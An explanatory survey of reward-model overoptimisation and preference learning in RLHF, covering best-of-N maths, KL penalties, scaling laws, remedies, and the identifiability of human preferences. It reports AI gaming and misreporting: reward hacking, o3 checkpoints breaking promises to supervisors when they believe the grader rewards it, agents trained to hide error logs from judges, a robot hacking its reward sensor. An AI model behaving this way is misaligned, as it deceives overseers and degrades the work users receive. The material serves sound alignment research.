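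Any reward, learned or programmed, can act only on responses that the policy already sometimes produces. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) therefore describes online preference training as reshaping a model's behaviour more than extending it. Training on good demonstrations, when they exist, can be much faster. In the pilot experiment of *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.311 on a set of hard tasks. Fifteen steps of GRPO on automatically checked rewards left it at 0.314, while a single pass of supervised training on the correct answers raised it to 0.785. The paper acknowledges that fifteen steps is very few, but the model's reward showed no upward trend during training.

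## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward?

A reward model overrates some responses and underrates others. These errors may cancel out on a random sample of responses, but training moves the policy towards the highest-scoring ones, which can score highly either because they are very good or because the reward model overrates them. Similarly, if ten companies bid for an oil field of unknown size, the winner has probably overestimated it.

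As training continues, the policy's score under the learned reward may keep rising while the true reward levels off or falls. This is called overoptimisation. Reward hacking is a broader term for earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task well.

### Choosing the best of N responses

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the policy's parameters. Suppose the score equals quality plus error, and quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

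A hypothetical noisy reward model adds a normal error with standard deviation 1 to every response's score. A misfiring one scores 99 responses in 100 exactly but adds a huge amount to the score of the other one. Its misfires vary so much in size that the response with the largest misfire in a batch always gets the highest score, whatever its quality.

| $N$ | Noisy model: score of the winner | Noisy model: quality of the winner | Misfiring model: quality of the winner |
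|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 2.78 | 1.39 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With the noisy model, half of every winning score is error, but quality keeps rising with more optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, for independent normal errors, the share of the score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Such errors make the score overstate quality, but they never make further optimisation harmful.

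The misfiring model does better than the noisy one when $N$ is small, because a small batch seldom contains a misfire. By $N = 1{,}000$ a batch almost certainly contains one, and the highest-scoring response is no better than a random one. The misfiring model ranks 99% of randomly chosen pairs correctly and the noisy model 75%, so someone choosing between them with a standard accuracy test would pick the wrong model for heavy optimisation.

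The damage depends on how the misfires vary in size. If each one added exactly 10 points, a batch of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and best-of-N would choose the best of those, with a quality of about 1.5. Quality would then recover as $N$ grew. It stays at zero only if larger samples continue to contain larger errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

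### What a KL penalty can and cannot hold back

Whether a KL penalty works depends on the same distinction. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

Suppose that under the reference policy, an error larger than $t$ occurs with probability $1/t^3$. Errors above a million then occur once in $10^{18}$ responses. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses raises its average score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003. The other 99,999 responses are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would take a divergence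 of at least 50.

The paper's name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper proves the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality. In that case, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A policy that produced their best string 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. The search found no sign of the catastrophic case, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

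Light-tailed errors can still cause failure if they depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, and adds errors only to those within one standard deviation of the average. These errors average zero, with a standard deviation of about 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre responses, because an error of 6 on a mediocre response is more common than a response whose quality is 6. (As the score rises, the average quality of responses with that score approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, not 0 as stated in the paper.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that this sort of dependence, rather than heavy tails, explains the overoptimisation that researchers observe.

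### Low error in training, high regret afterwards

In a paper at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, Leon Lang, Lukas Fluri and four co-authors showed how demanding a test of a reward model would have to be to rule out these problems before the model is used. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the training distribution, divided by the reward's range. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0, for the best possible policy, to 1, for the worst. They call a training distribution safe if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with error below $\varepsilon$ has regret below $L$.

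Any distribution that includes every possible response is safe if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For a single prompt, their condition becomes

$$\varepsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt 2}\,\min_y D(y),$$

where $D(y)$ is the share of the training data made up of response $y$. With a million equally common responses and an allowed regret of 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.00000007. No general condition can be much weaker, since theirs is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible. A real language model has far more than a million responses, and the rarest one sets the limit.

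Their illustration is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise helpful answers to dangerous questions. People can write a harmful answer in countless styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain almost no answers in that style, so the reward model could give them a very high score with no visible increase in its average error. A policy trained on that reward model could learn to answer in that style. Collecting different data may not help. If there are 100 harmful styles with no answers in common, at least one makes up no more than 1% of any dataset, so at an error tolerance of 1% every possible dataset is unsafe.

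A KL penalty makes this failure less likely but does not rule it out. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a billion times, and the reward model overrates that response by 3 points and scores everything else at 0. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the error is only three billionths of a point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the harmful response's probability by $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, before rescaling, and so gives it 99.99% of the time. Doubling $\beta$ reduces that to 0.3%, but an error of 6 points would bring it back to 99.99%, and an average error of six billionths is no easier to detect than one of three billionths. As a response becomes rarer, the penalty for producing it grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the size of the error that can go unnoticed grows in proportion to its rarity.

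Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF is unsafe in this sense whenever each prompt has some bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough. Their positive result for penalised training is modest. If the reward model is accurate enough, the trained policy will be better than the reference policy.

These results concern the worst reward model that could pass the test, and the proofs do not show that training would produce it. A network that has learned to penalise harmful answers in twenty languages will probably penalise harmful answers with emojis too, because its inductive bias favours the general rule. The paper calls its results weak evidence and leaves open how far such failures explain the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that people keep finding. The theorem does establish that a low average error does not by itself guarantee safety.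 Pessimistic learning, described earlier, addresses the same gap in coverage.

### The curves of 2022

Overoptimisation was well known by 2022, but measuring it with human labellers would have taken a very large number of labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

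The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two simple formulas fitted the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples, and the gain falls to zero by $d = 5$. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

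Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at about the same divergence.

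Independent normal errors can't produce a falling curve, as the noisy-model example showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where cues such as length no longer correlate with quality.

The gold model is also the main weakness of the experiment. Its labels never contradict each other, and its architecture and pretraining resemble those of the proxies, so the models may share errors that a person would notice. The experiment leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the difference between what labellers choose and what they want. The shape of the curves should hold for rewards learned from people, but the constants should not, and the decline may begin earlier when people judge the outputs.

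### Later measurements

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

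A question left over from 2022 was how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If response quality has standard deviation $\sigma$, the policy may move a divergence of at most $K$, and the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, then the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

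where $p$ is the chance that any given response is a suitable answer to a new prompt. The reasoning goes back to best-of-N. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ independent normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. Nobody can gain more than that by picking among responses they know something about.

The rule also suggests that the divergence should grow like the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies an increase of only about 2.3. Optimising further risks fitting the proxy's errors, while a policy stopped earlier doesn't make full use of the data.

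To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on new prompts, with $N$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact form remains uncertain. Returns clearly diminish fast, though. In the theory, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

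The theory explains less than the fit suggests. It assumes that the quality of each response is independent of all the others, so in the theory a policy can benefit only from responses that appeared in the comparisons. In the experiment every test prompt was new, so the whole gain came from generalisation, which the theory represents only through the constant $p$. The researchers also say they have yet to test human preferences and actual policy training. Even so, given this result, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to allow much harder optimisation.

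### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, reversing the best two. In a policy-gradient step, each response's probability changes in proportion to the difference between its score and the average. The second model therefore moves the policy away from the worst response faster, and at first it raises the true reward about 56 times as fast as the first model. With enough training, though, the first model does better, because it leads the policy to the best response while the second leads it to the second-best.

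Reward variance matters here, meaning the variance of the scores across the policy's current responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of this variance, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in the three-response example, but rescaling would not help a model whose scores already span its full range only because of responses that the policy almost never gives. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

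They used a reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several rewards, four of which appear below. They took prompts and ready-made responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
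| Learned from UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on a reward that ranked responses perfectly but compressed the gaps between their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward even worked better than the true reward. Across the five learned rewards and the compressed one, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed reward, which the researchers constructed to be accurate but slow. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.94.

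Accuracy still matters. Over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and sometimes fell. The researchers also tried four public reward models on other policies. The one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with it. Higher variance makes the policy change faster, but whether that change is useful depends on the reward model's accuracy. Best-of-N sampling doesn't update the policy, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

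Because reward variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models for all purposes. The argument is about optimisation and doesn't depend on where the reward came from, so it should hold for rewards learned from people. The size of the effect would have to be measured in each project.

### Remedies and their evidence

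**A KL penalty** is the standard precaution, but there is surprisingly little evidence that it improves the final trade-off. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run with a penalty followed the same curve as a run without one but stopped sooner, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings, and PPO already limits the size of each update. Early stopping is still useful to anyone who can't see the true reward and so can't tell when it peaks.

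**Fresh comparisons** attack the cause, because people then judge the responses that the current policy gives. The 2022 formula allows an estimate of the benefit. If engineers cover the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, the gain is exactly $\beta d$, so four rounds would multiply it by $1 + \log 4$, or about 2.4. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, which cannot both hold when the number of rounds $k$ is very large. They also note that new rounds don't reduce the ordinary noise that $\alpha$ reflects.

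The table of reward variances suggests a second benefit. Learning from the policy's own responses doubled the variance and raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered it elsewhere. These results and the human trials by Ziegler and colleagues, described earlier, make fresh comparisons the best-supported of the four remedies, though such comparisons can't correct people's systematic errors.

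Engineers can train an **ensemble** of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or data, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. They score each response by the lowest prediction, or by the average minus a penalty for spread. If three models give one response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 and another 0, 1 and 5, both average 2, but the first has a lowest score of 1.9 and the second 0. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake, as they may if they share pretraining and labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites two studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, though one of them, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states in its title that ensembles do not eliminate it.

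Duan and colleagues included an ensemble among the baselines for their Bayesian reward model. With 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble raised a small model's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 65.2%, but with 400,000 it lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 67.0%. Accuracy on fixed pairs is only weak evidence of resistance to optimisation, but the ensemble brought little or no gain for the extra compute needed to train and run several models.

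**Bayesian reward models** estimate their own uncertainty within a single network. Duan and colleagues do this by treating the factors in their reward model, and the weights on them, as probability distributions. Only a few factors are active, which should reduce the influence of spurious cues. On a test designed so that the worse response is longer and better formatted, their model's scores had a correlation of 0.12 with length, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In a best-of-N test, the gold score of the ordinary model's choices fell as $N$ grew, while that of the Bayesian model's choices did not.

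In addition to the gold-model evaluation, two experts compared 50 pairs of responses from a policy trained on the Bayesian reward and from the Llama model it started as. One preferred the trained policy by 52% to 42% and the other by 50% to 20%, with the rest ties. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because 50 pairs is a small sample. The comparison was also only with the starting model, so it can't show that people would notice any advantage over a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. For each of two starting models, training raised five of eight standard benchmark scores and lowered three.

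### When the grader stays the same

In all these cases the policy trains against a fixed target. *Rubric Curriculum RL* uses a different kind of grader, a language model that scores short stories against a rubric. During training on a fixed rubric, the average reward climbed steadily until it was close to the maximum, but the policy's win rate against its starting version, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, fluctuated without consistently improving.

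The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy learns the grader's quirks instead of learning to write. Part of the cause may be that a rubric score can't exceed 1. Once most stories score close to 1, the reward variance is tiny, which by the argument of Razin and colleagues leaves the policy little to learn from. The researchers' remedy addresses both possible causes. The grader compares stories with one another, which keeps the scores spread out, and every 100 steps the researchers add a criterion, which receives half the weight. The policy then kept improving for more than 1,000 steps and reached a win rate of about 75%, while training with the fixed rubric levelled off at between 55% and 65%. Human judges preferred the policy's writing to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.

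A fitted reward model is also a fixed grader with quirks, so training against a reward learned from people should likewise raise the reward while quality stays flat. The timing will probably differ, because a Bradley–Terry score has no maximum. Scores therefore need not lose their variance in the same way, and a policy could keep exploiting them for longer. The remedy carries over only in part, because people's comparisons aren't divided into criteria that engineers can introduce one by one.

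### Learning what the grader wants

In 2022, Gao and colleagues also warned that a capable enough policy might work out how its grader behaves and deliberately aim for a high score, and that their curves might then no longer hold. They did not expect to see this in their own experiments. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

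Reward-seeking, as they define it, is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. It is hard to observe, because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the developers' aims act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Simply telling the model what a grader wants is unreliable too, since it may recognise a test. So the researchers changed its beliefs by further training:

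1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that a model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

With an early version of o3, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap caused by beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

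A second set of tests makes it less likely that later versions simply absorb documents better. These tests used documents about harmless coding-style preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark someone prefers, and covered 14 coding evaluations. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or developers, later versions increasingly followed the grader's, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two other parties, the models' behavior changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

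How far this applies to RLHF is uncertain. The documents in the promise experiment described a grader for automatically checkable tasks, and the o3 run concentrated on capabilities. Højmark and colleagues argue that working out what the grader rewards helps in many different environments, so training on more environments should favour that strategy. This explanation would also cover reward models, which they count as graders. But the strategy has less opportunity to develop in ordinary RLHF, which often uses a single reward model, a KL penalty and a short run. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues don't isolate the effect of rewards learned from people, so the rise they measured can't be used as an estimate for such rewards.

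If reward-seeking arises there, the remedies for overoptimisation will not remove it. Fresh comparisons, ensembles and Bayesian models all aim to make the reward more accurate, but a reward-seeking policy would score as well as an honest one even on a perfectly accurate reward. The two would behave differently only when the policy predicts that its output won't be graded or that the grader can be fooled, and comparisons collected during training contain few such cases.

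## Can a learner tell what people want from the mistakes they make?

Suppose 70% of people choose answer A over answer B. Perhaps A is better and people choose wrongly 30% of the time, or perhaps B is better and they choose wrongly 70% of the time. Both explanations predict the same votes, so a learner can choose between them only by assuming something about how often people choose wrongly.

In the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability parameter $\lambda$, these votes fix the product of $\lambda$ and the reward gap at 0.85. They fit a gap of 0.85 with $\lambda = 1$ and a gap of −0.85 with $\lambda = -1$ equally well. Standard reward models exclude negative values of $\lambda$, which assumes that the majority is right about every pair.

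A more cautious learner might start out 95% confident that people err 30% of the time on such questions, and 5% confident that they err 70% of the time. As votes come in at 70% for A, its confidence that A is better approaches 95% but never goes higher, even after ten million votes.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend this problem to everything a person does. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

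For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and output $\pi$ regardless. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. A person who picks A over B might fit any row of this table:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| A | Takes the option they want more |
| B | Takes the option they want less |
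| Neither | Always takes A |

Watching people in varied environments removes many of the ambiguities discussed earlier, such as potential shaping, which arise even when the learner knows how people choose. But it doesn't let a learner who lacks that knowledge separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation, the reward is still undetermined. They see this as a case of David Hume's principle that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

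### Does a preference for simplicity help?

In supervised learning, a prior that favours short programs is a way around the no-free-lunch theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such a prior doesn't help here. Start with any program that contains a planner and a reward and reproduces the person's behaviour. Running it gives the policy $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of three degenerate pairs:

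- a planner that follows $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

If the extra lines take at most $c$ bits, each degenerate pair is at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest pair that fits. Another short addition negates both the planner and the reward. Someone who wants to stay healthy and is fairly good at it is then described as wanting to be ill and being correspondingly bad at it. A system that maximised this reversed reward would do the person as much harm as it could.

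The argument also depends on the reasonable pair, the one that matches our own judgements about the person, being much longer than the shortest pair. The degenerate pairs are close to the shortest in length, but small differences matter under Solomonoff's prior, where a pair 20 bits longer than another gets about a millionth of its weight. If the reasonable pair were the shortest, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, and the prior would give them less weight.

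Armstrong and Mindermann call this claim a conjecture and give informal arguments for it. One is that human biases are intricate. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may give a different answer when the questions come in another order. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one. The blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* summarises the case as the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does.

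But an explanation can contain more information than the data without taking more bits to write down. The shortest program that prints the first million square numbers works by squaring each number in turn. That program includes the rule for continuing the list, which the list itself does not. If people did work by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest account of their behaviour might likewise contain both, and the information about their biases would not make it any longer. The arguments for the conjecture would also prove too much, since they would apply equally well to separating the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions.

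The conjecture may still be true for a different reason. A brain may not have separate parts for wanting and planning. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might instead refer to neurons, habits and past experiences. A learner could use that description to predict what the person does, but somebody would still have to decide which parts of it count as goals and which as errors before the learner could help them.

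The reversed reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If adding the two minus signs takes 10 bits, the prior favours one version by about 1,000 to 1. Which version it favours may depend on whether the programming language has "maximise" or "minimise" as its basic operation, which has nothing to do with the person.

The argument depends on the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in a sufficiently odd language a single symbol could stand for the correct pair, which would then be the simplest. They exclude such languages by requiring that the constructions they use take few bits. That seems fair, since nobody could design an odd language like that without already knowing what the person wants. When they submitted the paper to the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018), a reviewer objected that the constants might be large and that the draft relied on a strong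 assumption about the complexity of biases. Their reply persuaded the reviewer about the assumption.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because a planner that just follows the policy takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

### How much do we have to assume?

A learner can use what we already know about people. Someone who opens an umbrella whenever it rains probably wants to stay dry, because a person who wanted to get wet would have to be very bad at getting what they want to do this every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) sets out assumptions of this kind. One is that people plan in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough by itself, because a person who always chose the worst action for their goals would also be consistent. The learner must also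 either assume that people are close to optimal or have some tasks where it already knows what they want.

These assumptions are easy to defend, and RLHF already includes a version of them in its increasing link function. So the impossibility result shows that part of what a reward model appears to learn about human wishes comes from its designers, but it doesn't show that RLHF can't work. Skalse and Abate point out that an inductive bias can play a similar role.

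If a learner assumes that people are generally competent, it is unlikely to get their preferences entirely backwards, but it still can't identify their particular mistakes. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long tasks take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. A learner that instead attributed the behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

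Shah and colleagues tested whether a learner could discover such biases for itself. Their simulated demonstrators moved around a grid towards rewards, and some were short-sighted, overconfident about risks or easily tempted by smaller rewards nearby. A neural network learned how the demonstrators planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. The researchers expected the method to improve with better neural planners, so the result is weak evidence about what larger networks could do now.

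Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help reveal what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think she will win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he will win because he seems confident. These two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Seeing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner would show which she wants, provided that we could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

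The distinction between planner and reward matters most when a system can influence the people it learns from. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, either they wanted it or the advertisement impaired their judgement. A system that treated every purchase as evidence of what people want would learn to manipulate them.

### When any reward signal might be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that can reach situations where the feedback itself is wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

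$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

If the corruption could take any form, the agent can't learn the true reward. Suppose a robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one possible world, showering is worth 1 and baking 0. In another, the values are reversed, and so is the corruption, so the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it spends a fraction $f$ of its time in the shower, it loses $1-f$ per step in the first world and $f$ in the second. The larger of these is always at least one half, and the most any policy could lose is 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in general, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible worst-case regret. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same result, treating human behaviour as a corrupted signal of the reward.

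Limiting the amount of corruption isn't enough to solve the problem. Suppose 100 states might have corrupted rewards, at most two of them do, and most states have fairly high true rewards. Everitt and colleagues construct cases like this in which the agent still loses 0.99 per step on average. Even an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward loses this much. Each state is the only source of information about its own reward, so the agent gets no evidence from other states that a high observed reward is corrupted.

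The agent can do much better if it can learn about a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. The table shows a case with two states, each worth 0 or 1, where the agent knows that at most one state gives corrupted reports.

| What each state reports on | Report from state 1 | Report from state 2 | Possible true rewards of states 1 and 2 |
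|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both states | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

When the agent observes both rewards from both states, it can get a wrong answer only if both states are corrupt. More generally, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the whole true reward function as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $q = 2$, for example, observations from five different states are enough, because at least three of them must be correct.

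Comparing reports from different places works best for faults tied to a place, such as a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. If judges in five places all mistake confidence for accuracy, the number of places with biased reports is $q = 5$, and the learner needs reports from at least 11 places, six of them free of the bias. In RLHF, evaluators should therefore work where the policy can't influence what they see.

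An agent without decoupled feedback can still limit the harm from corrupt rewards by choosing at random among states with high observed rewards, a method called quantilisation. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 reward per step. This guarantee assumes that good states are common and that the agent can stay in any state.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

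Mistaken feedback often comes from people who judge sensibly but lack information. In an early RLHF experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it appeared to be holding the ball, so people approved.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF learns from such judges. They assume that a person sees an observation $o$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which course of events $s$ produced it, and compares options by their expected value under that belief. If each course of events always produces the same observation $o(s)$, the reward model learns

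$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\,G(s'),$$

where $G(s')$ is the true total reward of $s'$. Training then finds the policy whose behaviour looks best to the judge.

In one example, an agent installs graphics software, and the judge sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so an empty log may mean that it made no attempt or that it hid a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 10, a visible failure −6, a hidden failure −8, and no attempt 0. A judge who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at −2.

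| Behaviour | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |
| Make no attempt | 0 | −2 |

RLHF teaches this agent to hide errors. Hiding them looks better to the judge than showing them unless the judge thinks a hidden failure is at least 75% likely. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if it makes the judge overestimate its results by more, on average, than the best policy does, and also looks better than the best policy overall.

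The opposite mistake occurs when judges are too suspicious. Suppose another installation always succeeds and is worth 10, but a success leaves an empty log. The agent can produce a long log that proves the success, but this annoys the user and subtracts 2 points. If the judge thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a success or no attempt, they will value the empty log at 5 and the long log at 8. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to write the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification: the policy gives up true reward to reduce the judge's underestimate. In their version of the example, the installation can also fail. A very trusting judge then teaches the agent to skip the installation, since an empty log looks like a success and an attempt could produce an error message.

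They prove that if the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is simple. Writing $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the judge's average overestimate and underestimate, every policy satisfies

$$\text{apparent average} = \text{true average} + \bar E^+ - \bar E^-.$$

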